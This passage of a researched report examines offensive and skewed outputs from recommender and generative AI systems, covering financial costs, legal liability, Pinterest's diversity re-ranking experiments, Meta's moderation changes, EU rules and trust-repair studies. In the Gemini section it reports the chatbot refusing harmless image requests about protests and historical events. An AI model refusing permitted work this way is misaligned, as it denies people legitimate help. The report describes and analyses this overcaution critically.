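The same problem affects any attempt to estimate the cost of a scandal from one day's trading. If a company's abnormal return typically varies by about 1.5% a day for no obvious reason, a fall would have to be around 3% to stand out. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $60 billion, so an offensive alert could destroy several billion dollars of value without a detectable fall in the share price.

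Combining many incidents makes smaller losses detectable because the noise partly cancels out. With 100 unrelated incidents at companies like this one, researchers could detect an average loss of about 0.3%. Incidents that all happened during one market fall would not count as unrelated, because they would share the same noise.

The existing studies are much smaller. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examines five US financial firms and reports an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% in three days. An average of five can depend heavily on one firm; if one had fallen by 80%, it alone would account for 16 of the 21 points. The industry's loss is smaller than many shares' ordinary movement in an hour. These were banks and similar firms, not platforms, so neither figure is a sensible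 estimate of what an insulting recommendation would cost Google or Meta.

Jiang and colleagues, whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already accounted for that risk. If so, the price fall after an incident understates the full cost, especially now that most large companies disclose AI risks.

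### When another company's name is on the output

The public sometimes sees a different company from the one that runs a recommender. In June 2026, the American outdoor retailer REI advertised a bicycle on Instagram with a picture showing handlebars at both ends. The ad ran for about a week and drew a lot of mockery before it came down on June 22, according to TechSpot.

REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI tool for personalising ads, and that the tool had created the picture by altering a photograph from the supplier. REI called the result "inaccurate and inappropriate" and left the programme, PPC Land reports. The fault was obvious even to people who don't cycle, and some users found the use of AI especially objectionable from a company that markets itself on a love of the outdoors.

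The damage extended to the bicycle's maker, Van Rysel, whose name the tool had also garbled on the frame (The Interline, 2026). Van Rysel had even less to do with the decision than REI, but its garbled name appeared on a bicycle that nobody could ride. The OECD's AI-written entry, *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash*, classes the harm as reputational but gives no sales figures or survey results to show how large it was.

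REI's impossible bicycle was funny, but if the same tool had darkened or lightened a model's skin, or put her in a costume that mocked her culture, the publicity would have been much worse. Explaining that Meta's software did it might not have helped. In the YouGov survey on chatbot errors, about twice as many people held the company using the chatbot responsible as held its developer responsible. Companies that use other people's AI also seem less prepared. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned investors of the relevant risk in 24% of incidents when they only deployed the system, compared with 58% when they only provided it.

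News outlets are in REI's position when an app puts a false headline above a link to their story, as Google Discover did with PCMag's report on drones. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing Spillover Crises in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that a crisis caused by generative AI can spread to other organisations in the same sector. A reader who sees several garbled news summaries could decide that online news in general is unreliable, which may harm outlets that had no part in the errors.

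### Ranking other people's words and publishing your own

Businesses that suffer this kind of harm may be able to sue. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over an AI Overview shown above its search results. The overview had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently because the software mixed them up with companies that really were dubious. The publishers had demanded that Google stop, and Google had not responded adequately, according to Techdirt's account of the ruling.

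Search engines in Germany have long had protection from liability for the pages they list, because other people write them. A list of links can rank a false article first without the search engine itself asserting anything in it. The court held that AI Overviews are different, for three reasons that PPC Land (2026) sets out:

1. The overview answers in its own words and with its own structure. In this case it opened by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices, then listed warning signs and tips.
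2. It made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court called these "the defendant's own statements".
3. If the law treated such claims like search results, their victims would have no remedy, since there would be no original author to sue.

Google argued that users could check the answer against the sources. The court rejected this argument. An invented link between two companies would be hard to check anyway, because no source mentions it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

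The same distinction applies to news apps. An app resembles a traditional search engine when it gathers, scores and orders other people's stories, but is closer to the AI Overview when it writes a headline, topic label or alert. On the court's reasoning, a platform could be responsible for a false sentence in an alert even if it was not responsible for the article underneath. Even if a skewed ranking treated a group badly, it would give that group no false sentence to sue over if it contained only other people's accurate articles.

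The ruling is only a preliminary injunction from a regional court, and Google has said it will appeal. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The case also concerned false claims about businesses, whereas Fable's advice to read the occasional white author was insulting but made no factual claim that a court could find false.

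Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, a trivial sum for a company its size unless there are many violations. Changing the product could cost more. No company can guarantee that a language model will never invent a claim, so Techdirt suggests that Google might have to withdraw AI Overviews in Germany if higher courts agree.

Regulators can impose much larger penalties. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6%. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that such penalties could make harm to the public a serious financial risk for companies, even when users stay and the share price doesn't move. But regulators can fine a platform only for breaking a rule, and many insulting or lopsided recommendations don't break any.

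## What have platforms changed in their systems and policies?

Platforms have removed features, blocked words, rearranged feeds, given users more control and explained some of their ranking decisions. But Meta has also reduced moderation so that it removes fewer harmless posts. The most detailed results come from Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving pictures. It showed more varied skin tones in fashion recommendations without a detectable change in how much people saved, but did not test whether they trusted the company more.

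For many other changes, companies have published little beyond an announcement:

| Response | Example | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a feature | Fable's AI summaries | An announcement |
| Filtering | Google's promised guardrails for alerts | An announcement |
| Re-ranking | Pinterest's variety of skin tones | Results of live experiments |
| User controls | Pinterest's skin-tone filter | A fivefold rise in use |
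| Correcting a fault | X's missing data on friends | An announcement |
| Moderating less | Meta's rules since January 2025 | Error rates and estimates of how much rule-breaking content remains |

### Removing a feature or spacing out risky items

Platforms can stop an insulting output by withdrawing the feature that produces it, even if nobody understands the cause. For example, Google Photos can't label anyone a gorilla if it never uses that label. But everyone who found the feature useful loses it, and the original fault may remain. When Facebook disabled its topic prompts, viewers could no longer see the "Primates" label, but that alone would not have stopped other parts of the recommender from using it.

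A filter keeps the feature but blocks some of its output, which can leave gaps in a feed. Pinterest engineers He, He and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that filtering sometimes disappointed users when the app had nothing suitable to fill those gaps. In mid-2025 Pinterest therefore began to spread out pictures with "elevated quality risk". Each risky picture lowers the score of later ones, by an amount that shrinks with distance. For example, the third risky picture in a row gets a penalty of 1 for the picture immediately before it and 1/2 for the one before that. The app multiplies the total, 1.5, by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the picture's score.

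Spacing suits material that people can tolerate in small amounts, such as low-quality pictures, but it would not help with a slur, which can offend the first time it appears.

### How re-ranking adds variety

Re-ranking can also reduce repetition. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method for search results and text summaries that also works for recommendations. A recommender using it would build a list as follows:

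1. Put the most relevant item first.
2. Measure how similar each remaining item is to the items already chosen, usually by taking the closest match.
3. Give each remaining item a score, and add the one with the highest score to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

The score is

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to items already chosen,

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the company sets. At 1 the app ignores variety, and at 0 it ignores relevance.

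Suppose a shopping app has already chosen a picture of a red dress on a pale-skinned model, and λ is 0.7. The next candidate is almost the same picture, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9. Another shows a dress in the same style on a dark-skinned model, with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.2. Their scores are:

- Near-duplicate: (0.7 × 0.88) − (0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.35
- Different picture: (0.7 × 0.80) − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.50

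The app shows the different picture, which scores 0.08 lower on relevance but adds variety. It would have shown the near-duplicate if λ had been above about 0.9.

The result depends on what the company counts as similar. If this app compared only the cut and colour of the dresses, it would treat both candidates as near-duplicates, and the formula would not vary the models' skin tones. A news app that compared only topics could show ten topics but take every story from an American outlet.

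### Pinterest's tests of more varied skin tones

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest used re-ranking to show a wider range of skin tones. Software sorts pictures of people into four skin tone ranges, from lightest to darkest. Pinterest says it does not try to predict users' ethnicity, so it avoids the risk of insulting someone with a wrong guess. It diversifies only some categories, such as fashion and beauty, because skin tone is irrelevant to searches for things like kitchen shelves.

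The team first used a method called round robin, which puts the pictures from each range in a separate pile and takes the best one from each pile in turn. This guarantees variety as long as no pile runs out, but largely ignores how relevant the pictures are.

Pinterest later switched to a determinantal point process (DPP), which scores a whole set of pictures on their relevance and their similarity to one another. For two pictures with similarity s, the variety part of the calculation depends on 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.96 when s is 0.2. A DPP can still choose two similar pictures if both are relevant enough.

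To measure variety, Silva and colleagues calculated the share of requests for which all four ranges appeared near the top of the results. The live tests lasted at least three weeks and included hundreds of thousands or millions of users per group:

| Part of Pinterest | Change tested | Effect on variety | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Round robin added, 2020 | +250% | Positive |
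| Related products | Round robin added, 2020 | +270% | Neutral |
| Related products | DPP instead of round robin, 2022 | Small decrease | Clicks and saves up more than 5% |
| New users' home feed | Simpler round robin across more categories, 2021 | +650% | Neutral |

The percentages are relative to the group without the change, so an increase of 250% could still leave most searches without all four ranges. The 2022 test suggests that round robin had reduced relevance more than necessary. With DPP, the share of users who bought something also rose by 1.3%.

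A re-ranker can choose only from the candidates it receives, so Pinterest also changed how it gathered them. For new users' home feeds, this raised the variety measure by a further 63%. For related products, the candidates became 8% more varied by the same measure, but the final recommendations improved by only about 1%. Neither change can help if Pinterest has too few suitable pictures of dark-skinned people.

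### Did users want the variety?

*Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports a more detailed test of how people responded. For about a month in spring 2023, Pinterest randomly assigned 638,683 users in six countries to see either its usual picture recommendations or a more balanced set when they tapped on a fashion item. The usual system looked for visually similar pictures, so it tended to match the fashion model's skin tone as well as the clothes.

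The new version increased the exposure of pictures with deeper skin tones (the two darker ranges) by about 33%, though lighter-skinned people still appeared in more than 70% of the pictures shown. Saves of pictures with deeper skin tones rose by about 15%, while total saves rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. The uncertainty range for total saves runs from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 4%, so the test rules out a large loss but not a small one.

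With the new feed, people who had previously seen varied pictures and often saved those with deeper skin tones saved about 11% more pictures overall. For everyone else, the estimated change was slightly negative but not significant. This suggests that the old feed had served a minority of users poorly. One 17-year-old user had complained that she had to type "black" to see people of colour.

Some of the extra saves may simply reflect the extra exposure. If exposure rose by 33% and saves by 15%, then saves per showing fell by about 14%:

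1.15 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 0.86.

Yet *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports that the save rate for pictures with deeper skin tones increased. The figures may be compatible, because that analysis looked at individual requests, and an average across requests can differ from a ratio of totals. People also didn't hide more pictures than before, so the new recommendations don't seem to have annoyed them.

Pinterest introduced the change to everyone in May 2023. Nine months later, users were still saving a more varied set of pictures than before the launch, though the increase was smaller than during the experiment. By then no group was getting the old version, so other changes could have contributed. In a second experiment, with about 838,000 users, adding variety in body type made no detectable difference to total saves. The uncertainty range was narrower this time, about 1.5% in either direction.

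Kumar, Silva and Singh (2025, *Inclusive Platform Design*) registered a trial with the same design and size in April 2025, two years after it ended. Registering a trial after it ends can't show that researchers chose their analyses before seeing the results. Silva and Singh also work at Pinterest, which had an interest in a favourable finding.

### What Pinterest has reported since

He and colleagues report that when Pinterest removed variety from its main feed, people saved more pictures on the first day but fewer by the second week. In another test, removing the diversification algorithm DPP reduced a measure of time spent by more than 2% after the first week. A company that tested a more repetitive feed for a single day could therefore conclude that users preferred it.

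These results concern variety in subjects and styles, not the skin tones of people in the pictures. In early 2025 Pinterest replaced DPP in this feed with a faster method, which compares nearby items and lowers the scores of themes that have already appeared often. It can use more information to measure similarity, including images, text and which pictures people save together. This may make the feed less repetitive, but a feed that alternates between gardens, cakes and hairstyles could still show only white people.

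*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a system that gives more exposure to pictures that are new or that Pinterest has rarely shown. Users who got the system engaged more with these pictures in three major parts of the app than a comparison group who did not. The system addresses the feedback loop behind popularity bias, but it doesn't guarantee more exposure for any particular culture, because a new picture can come from a group that is already well represented.

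### When Google's correction went too far

In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Gemini is not a recommender, but image generators have a similar skew, often showing light-skinned men when a request doesn't specify a person's appearance. To counter this, Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, partly because its users come from all over the world.

The correction also affected requests that already implied who should appear. Users posted pictures of a Black woman as an American founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The Associated Press could not verify the prompts used to make them, but Google acknowledged that Gemini could "overcompensate" and produce inaccurate or offensive images. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

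Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search business, said that many people who ask for a picture of someone walking a dog might want to see a range of people, but that those who ask for a particular ethnicity or cultural setting should get what they asked for. Applying the same correction to both kinds of request replaced one cultural error with another. Some critics saw the result as anti-white bias, and Elon Musk called it "racist".

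Google had also made Gemini too cautious. Raghavan said it had refused some harmless requests, and in an Associated Press test it would not generate images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. A tool meant to work well for everyone could therefore be useless to someone looking for a picture of a protest against racism.

Google promised extensive testing before restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In August 2024 it began to bring the feature back with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used English. Raghavan had warned that Gemini might still occasionally produce offensive images. That disclaimer disappointed Sourojit Ghosh, a researcher at the University of Washington, who thought a company with Google's data should be able to avoid offensive results.

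Pinterest ran less risk of this kind of error because its system reorders existing pictures, so it couldn't generate an image of a Black Nazi soldier, and because it applies the correction only to chosen categories. Re-ranking could still produce the wrong results for some searches. For example, someone looking for traditional Korean wedding clothes might not want a deliberate mix of ethnicities, even though the search is about fashion.

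### Letting users choose

With user controls, a platform doesn't have to find one setting that suits everyone. Pinterest lets people narrow beauty and fashion searches by skin tone, hair pattern and body type, according to Fast Company Middle East. It also labels AI-generated pictures and lets users ask to see fewer of them. This might satisfy people who object to AI itself, as many of Fable's users did.

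A Pinterest representative told Social Media Today that use of the skin-tone filter had increased fivefold in a year. Without the starting share, that figure doesn't show how many people want the filter.

A filter also leaves the default feed unchanged. The 17-year-old could already control what Pinterest showed her by typing "black", but she complained that she had to do it. A white user could get pictures of people like herself without doing anything. The balanced recommendations helped people who wanted more variety without making them search for a setting.

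User controls are more useful for preferences that a company can't safely guess. In June 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based social app, introduced "Your Algo", which lets people choose what their feed shows, according to IT之家's *X平台官宣调整推荐算法* (2026). Someone could use a control like this to avoid jokes about her religion without the company inferring what she believes. But she probably wouldn't think to change the setting until she had seen an offensive joke.

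### Finding and explaining a fault at X

On July 13, 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X's recommender had been missing data on which users follow each other. As a result, people saw fewer replies from friends, and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". X corrected the fault to make friends more visible, as reported in Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026).

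Users could easily have mistaken this fault, like TikTok's outage, for a policy. Someone who found her replies full of hostile strangers might have thought X was promoting arguments on purpose. The correction doesn't rule out other causes of hostility, such as a ranker that favours posts likely to provoke anger.

Bier's announcement included no figures for how much the correction reduced hostile replies. Showing users more from their friends could make conversations more pleasant, but it could also narrow the range of people they hear from. The change would do little for someone whose friends post hateful material.

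X has also published parts of its recommendation code, first in 2023, when it was still Twitter, and again in January 2026. Outsiders can use such code to see which kinds of information a ranker uses and how it combines them. But when a model learns its weights from users' behaviour, outsiders also need those weights and realistic data to find out what it would recommend. Even complete code can't show whether the results insult a particular group, so publishing it doesn't replace an audit of real feeds.

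### Meta's case for moderating less

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as one reason (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Meta also stopped searching proactively for rule-breaking posts, except in the most serious categories, such as terrorism and child exploitation. The new rules allowed some previously banned posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*).

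Meta argued that it had been removing too many harmless posts. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed the changes, which closely matched its own recommendations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave more qualified support. EFF (2025) said automated moderation had caused many mistakes, and cited a report that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions to everyone, not just to prominent American political disputes.

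Badly applied rules can do the most harm to the groups they are meant to protect, which is a serious argument for moderating less. For example, a filter that removes a bully's post for containing a slur might also remove a gay user's post that quotes the slur to describe being bullied.

By August 2025 Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) later put its precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that are correct:

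precision = correct removals ÷ all removals.

But a company can improve its precision by leaving more harmful posts online. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and changes its filter so that it removes a post only when it is more certain:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 900 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 300 | 50 |
| Precision | 75% | 91% |
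| Hateful posts left online | 100 | 500 |

Mistaken removals fall by 83%, but five times as many hateful posts stay online. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a company weighs an unfair removal against a hateful post left online, and these two errors may affect different people.

Social Media Today raised a similar objection to Meta's figures, arguing that fewer removals naturally produce fewer mistakes. It reported a 20% fall in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment. Engadget also noted that Meta removed far fewer Facebook posts for hateful content.

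Enforcement mistakes seem less serious as a share of all posts than as a share of enforcement actions. Meta said that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted. For 200 billion items, that could mean up to 200 million mistakes. A precision of 91% means that about one enforcement action in 11 was wrong. The number of false positives, meaning actions against posts that broke no rule, rose by more than 100% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

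Meta uses prevalence, an estimate of how much rule-breaking content appears on its platforms, as evidence that moderating less hasn't exposed people to more harm. It reported that prevalence stayed consistent across most problem areas in late 2025. Exceptions included increases in bullying on Facebook and violent content on both platforms, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

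The prevalence of violating posts is hard to compare over time when the rules change. If Meta stops banning a type of insult, posts containing it no longer count as violations, even if users see them more often. Meta says it kept its protections against antisemitism, so comparisons may be more reliable for antisemitic posts than for posts about immigrants or LGBTQ people. Meta could make the figures comparable by applying its 2024 rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change.

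### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can choose its own response. Four of its articles apply directly to recommenders:

- Article 27 requires platforms, except small companies, to explain in plain language the main factors that determine their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to choose between them easily.
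- Article 34 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks.
- Article 35 requires those services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include changing the recommender.
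- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests.

None of these articles requires equal exposure for every culture. A feed without profiling could be more skewed than a personalised one. If a music app met Article 38 by showing everyone the most played songs in Europe, a Portuguese listener might see fewer Portuguese songs than before. A feed of the latest posts from accounts she follows would avoid that problem, but wouldn't help her discover new artists.

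In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The apps had been returning these users to the personalised feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had brought the case.

The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. Better access to data would make X's recommendations easier to audit, though the fine did not concern how X chooses posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate part of its investigation to cover whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from its recommender, including those of a planned switch to one based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI.

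## Do apologies, explanations and openness about data restore trust?

An apology or explanation can improve people's opinion of an AI system, or of the company behind it, after an error. But none of the experiments described here shows that either can restore trust lost through a cultural insult. Most tested how chatbots and robots should respond to ordinary mistakes. Two written scenarios come closer to a cultural insult, one about a weight-loss advertisement on social media and one about a chatbot that suggested stereotypically female careers. Openness about training data can raise trust before anything goes wrong, and part of that extra trust can remain despite clear evidence of racial bias.

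Trust repair is whatever a company says or does to win back trust after a failure. Pareek and colleagues (2024) describe three common strategies from research on robots: apologising, denying responsibility and promising to do better. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a 2022 review of robot studies that found no consistent effects of trust repair.

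Raising trust is also easier than restoring it. The share of lost trust that a message restores is

(trust after the message − trust without it) ÷ (trust before the failure − trust without it).

An apology can raise trust without fully restoring it. Suppose an insulted group's trust in a news app falls from 5.3 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale if the company says nothing, but only to 3.1 if it apologises. The apology has restored 0.8 of the 3.0 points lost, or about 27%, but it would look like a clear success if a study compared only the 2.3 and the 3.1. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations did not return trust in a robot to its original level. However, the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover.

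### Should a company promise more people or better technology?

Srinivasan and Abi tested what a company should say about preventing the next error. They told 368 people that a mistake by either an algorithm or employees had led to Fiat Chrysler's cruise control recall. Participants then read that the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision of its manufacturing. Their attitude towards the brand, from 1 to 7, was:

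| Promise | After an algorithm's error | After employees' error |
|---|---|---|
| More technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| More managerial supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

People liked the company more when the remedy matched the cause of the error. Srinivasan and Abi therefore advise companies to publicise technological supervision after an algorithm errs and to keep quiet about human supervision, though they acknowledge that human supervision may be what fixes the problem.

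The experiment had no group that read about the error without a promise. The researchers' earlier experiment on the same recall provides a baseline, with brand attitudes of 4.59 after the algorithm's error and 4.17 after the employees' error. Compared with that baseline, promising better technology after an algorithm's error barely improved brand attitudes, while promising more managers lowered them by nearly half a point. This comparison is weak because the two experiments used different participants.

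The promises also barely changed what people expected. Those who read about managerial supervision rated the likelihood of more human supervision at 5.41, compared with 5.06 among those who read about technology. Oddly, this small difference in expectations went with a larger difference in opinions of the brand, and the result needs replication.

Facebook took the opposite approach in 2017, after an algorithm's error led to antisemitic advertisements. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced "more human review and oversight". The recall experiment suggests that this was the wrong message, but that experiment involved a faulty cruise control, and nobody seems to have repeated it with an offensive output. People may want a machine to check another machine for defects but a person to decide whether a joke about burial clothes is acceptable.

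### Does it help to explain an offensive recommendation?

For a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, Samvav (2025), in *How do user-friendly explanations influence customer reactions to algorithmic failures?*, asked participants to imagine that they had struggled with their body image for years, although their weight was healthy. A social media platform then showed them an advertisement that said "Struggling with belly fat? Start shedding it today – no excuses." They reported it and received one of four replies from customer service:

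- The basic reply confirmed that the platform had received the complaint and was working on its recommendations.
- The technical reply blamed outdated patterns in the data.
- The empathetic reply apologised and recognised that the advertisement might have been upsetting.
- The combined reply did both.

Participants rated their satisfaction and how fairly the company had treated them, both from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference from the basic reply at least this large if the two replies worked equally well. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

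| Reply | Satisfaction | Fair treatment | p-value for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5.28 | 5.08 | |
| Empathetic | 5.41 | 5.15 | 0.120 |
| Technical | 5.44 | 5.21 | 0.056 |
| Combined | 5.44 | 5.01 | 0.047 |

Only the combined reply raised satisfaction significantly, and Samvav recommends it to companies. But the technical reply produced the same average satisfaction to two decimal places, so the thesis gives little reason to think that adding empathy helped. People who received the combined reply also gave the lowest ratings for fair treatment. Making three comparisons also increases the probability that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and none of the replies meets it.

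The whole effect was 0.16 points. Even people who got the basic reply were fairly satisfied, so the imagined insult may not have upset them much. Most participants were students or young adults. The questions were about satisfaction with the service, not trust in the platform. Because everyone received a reply, the thesis can't show that silence is worse than an explanation. Samvav also acknowledges that a remark about weight may provoke a different reaction from one about race or religion.

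*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested apologies for a biased recommendation. The study showed 162 people a conversation in which a user called Alice tells a chatbot that she likes problem-solving and teamwork. The chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and Alice asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. Participants then saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each. One apology was just "I'm sorry", one blamed stereotypes in the training data, and one acknowledged that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices. The same list of engineering careers followed each apology.

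After the chatbot made a sexist suggestion, people preferred the empathic apology to both the explanation and the bare apology. They did not prefer the explanation to the bare apology by a statistically significant margin. When the chatbot had only got the time of a booking wrong, people preferred the explanation. Some thought that blaming the training data for the sexist suggestion sounded like an excuse. The wording may also have made the explanation less popular, because it repeated the stereotype that a woman would be interested in teaching.

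Participants disagreed about how serious the chatbot's error was. In their comments, 40% called the biased suggestion a minor error and 19% a major one. One person thought Alice was oversensitive, while another saw "blatant sexism" and would trust the chatbot far less. If a company sends everyone the same apology, it will probably seem excessive to some users and dismissive to others.

Participants also said they would be less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the biased suggestion than after the wrong booking time. This is some evidence that bias damages trust more than an ordinary factual error does. But the study measured which apology people preferred, and they could prefer one even if neither restored their trust. The scenario also had the fictional Alice thank the chatbot whichever apology they chose.

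The thesis and the chatbot study differ on whether explanations help. Samvav's participants each judged a single reply, while Ashktorab and colleagues' participants compared two, which makes differences in tone more noticeable. An explanation may also work better when it describes a fault the company can fix, such as outdated data, than when it blames the system's prejudice on everything it has learned.

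Apologies and explanations both helped after ordinary misunderstandings. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used a customer-service chatbot in a simulated online shop. When the chatbot misunderstood them or failed to understand, an apology or an explanation of its response raised trust compared with no repair, and neither kind of strategy was significantly better overall. Asking customers questions didn't help, perhaps because it left the repair to them.

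### Who should apologise, and who should take the blame?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a system should accept blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 participants rated AI agents as more intelligent and likeable when the agents sincerely accepted blame than when they blamed others. But *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which a robot repaired trust best by attributing its failure to outside causes, and worst by attributing it to a lack of integrity. The type of agent may explain the difference. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which human-like agents did better when they accepted blame, and machine-like agents did better when they blamed their surroundings.

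The result about integrity is awkward for a company that has insulted someone. Facebook's "Primates" prompt appeared six years after Google Photos made a similar mistake. If this happened because nobody had tested for it, saying so might make Facebook look indifferent to Black users. Facebook might still be right to say so, because the people it insulted deserve to know.

A company's apology also differs from one that its software writes. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot can't truly apologise, because it lacks moral agency and can't intentionally change its behaviour. It adds that a routine apology for serious harm may itself be insulting. This argument doesn't apply to a manager at Google, who can take responsibility and order a change, but it would apply to an automatic "Sorry about that!" underneath a racial slur.

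### Why an apology that keeps the feature can fail

When Fable first apologized, it kept the AI that had insulted Tiana Trammell, and she deleted the app. She had reason to doubt any promise to do better, since the same software could insult her again. Research on robots suggests that trust would be harder to repair after a second insult. According to the review of earlier studies in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate. A robot that broke a promise also lost more trust than one that had used a simpler repair.

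A promise to send no more offensive alerts would be almost impossible for a large platform to keep. If the invented platform that sends 50 offensive alerts a day prevented 99% of them, it would still send one every two days, or about 183 a year. Each new screenshot would show that the company had broken its promise. The company could instead promise something it controls, such as having a person check every alert about race and publishing the number of offensive alerts each month. Or it could promise to withdraw the feature, which users could check for themselves.

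Compensation may restore trust better than apologies or explanations. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people did an online task with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust, either morally or by performing badly. Moral violations did more damage than poor performance to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation repaired trust better than an apology, a denial, an explanation or silence.

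It isn't obvious what would compensate someone for a racial insult, and a five-dollar voucher could easily make things worse. Compensation for skew is easier to imagine. If a music app discovered that it had shown Portuguese songs too rarely for a year, it could show them more often the next year or pay the artists for lost plays. No experiment has tested whether either remedy would restore the artists' trust.

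### When openness raises trust that a system hasn't earned

A company could also try to gain trust by showing the data its system learned from. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a set of labelled photos supposedly used to train a system to recognise facial expressions. The labels were either all correct or half wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

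The researchers measured three kinds of trust from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust, a belief that the system is competent and reliable, depended on how credible participants thought the training data was and on what results they had seen:

| Results shown | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Unbiased | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Biased | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

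Credible data made a difference of more than two points when people had seen no results, but almost no difference when they had seen biased results.

The other two kinds of trust were affective trust, an emotional bond with the system, and behavioural trust, a willingness to act on its judgement. Both stayed higher among people who found the data credible, even after they saw biased results. In the biased version, accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised behavioural trust by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. People could therefore doubt the system's competence and still be more willing to follow it. Chen and Sundar warn that this could lead users to overtrust a system that makes obvious errors.

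Accurate labels also don't show that a system is fair, because every face in a collection can be labeled correctly even if the collection contains hardly any Black people. About 80% of the participants were white and 8% were Black, so the averages are weak evidence about the people whom the system failed.

Chen and Sundar also tested signs of diversity in an experiment with 597 people, reported in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024). Racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it was linked to higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people assume that a system is fair because its data or labellers seem representative. Inviting feedback gave users a greater sense of control, which was associated with more behavioural trust, but white users found the system less usable when it invited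 feedback after showing no bias.

A sign of diversity is informative only if fair systems are more likely to display it than unfair ones. Suppose half of all news apps treat every group fairly, and 80% of both fair and unfair apps advertise a diverse team of labellers. A user who sees the advertisement should still think there is a 50% chance that the app is fair. If only 20% of unfair apps could advertise such a team, the chance would rise to 80%:

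(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ ((0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2)) = 0.8.

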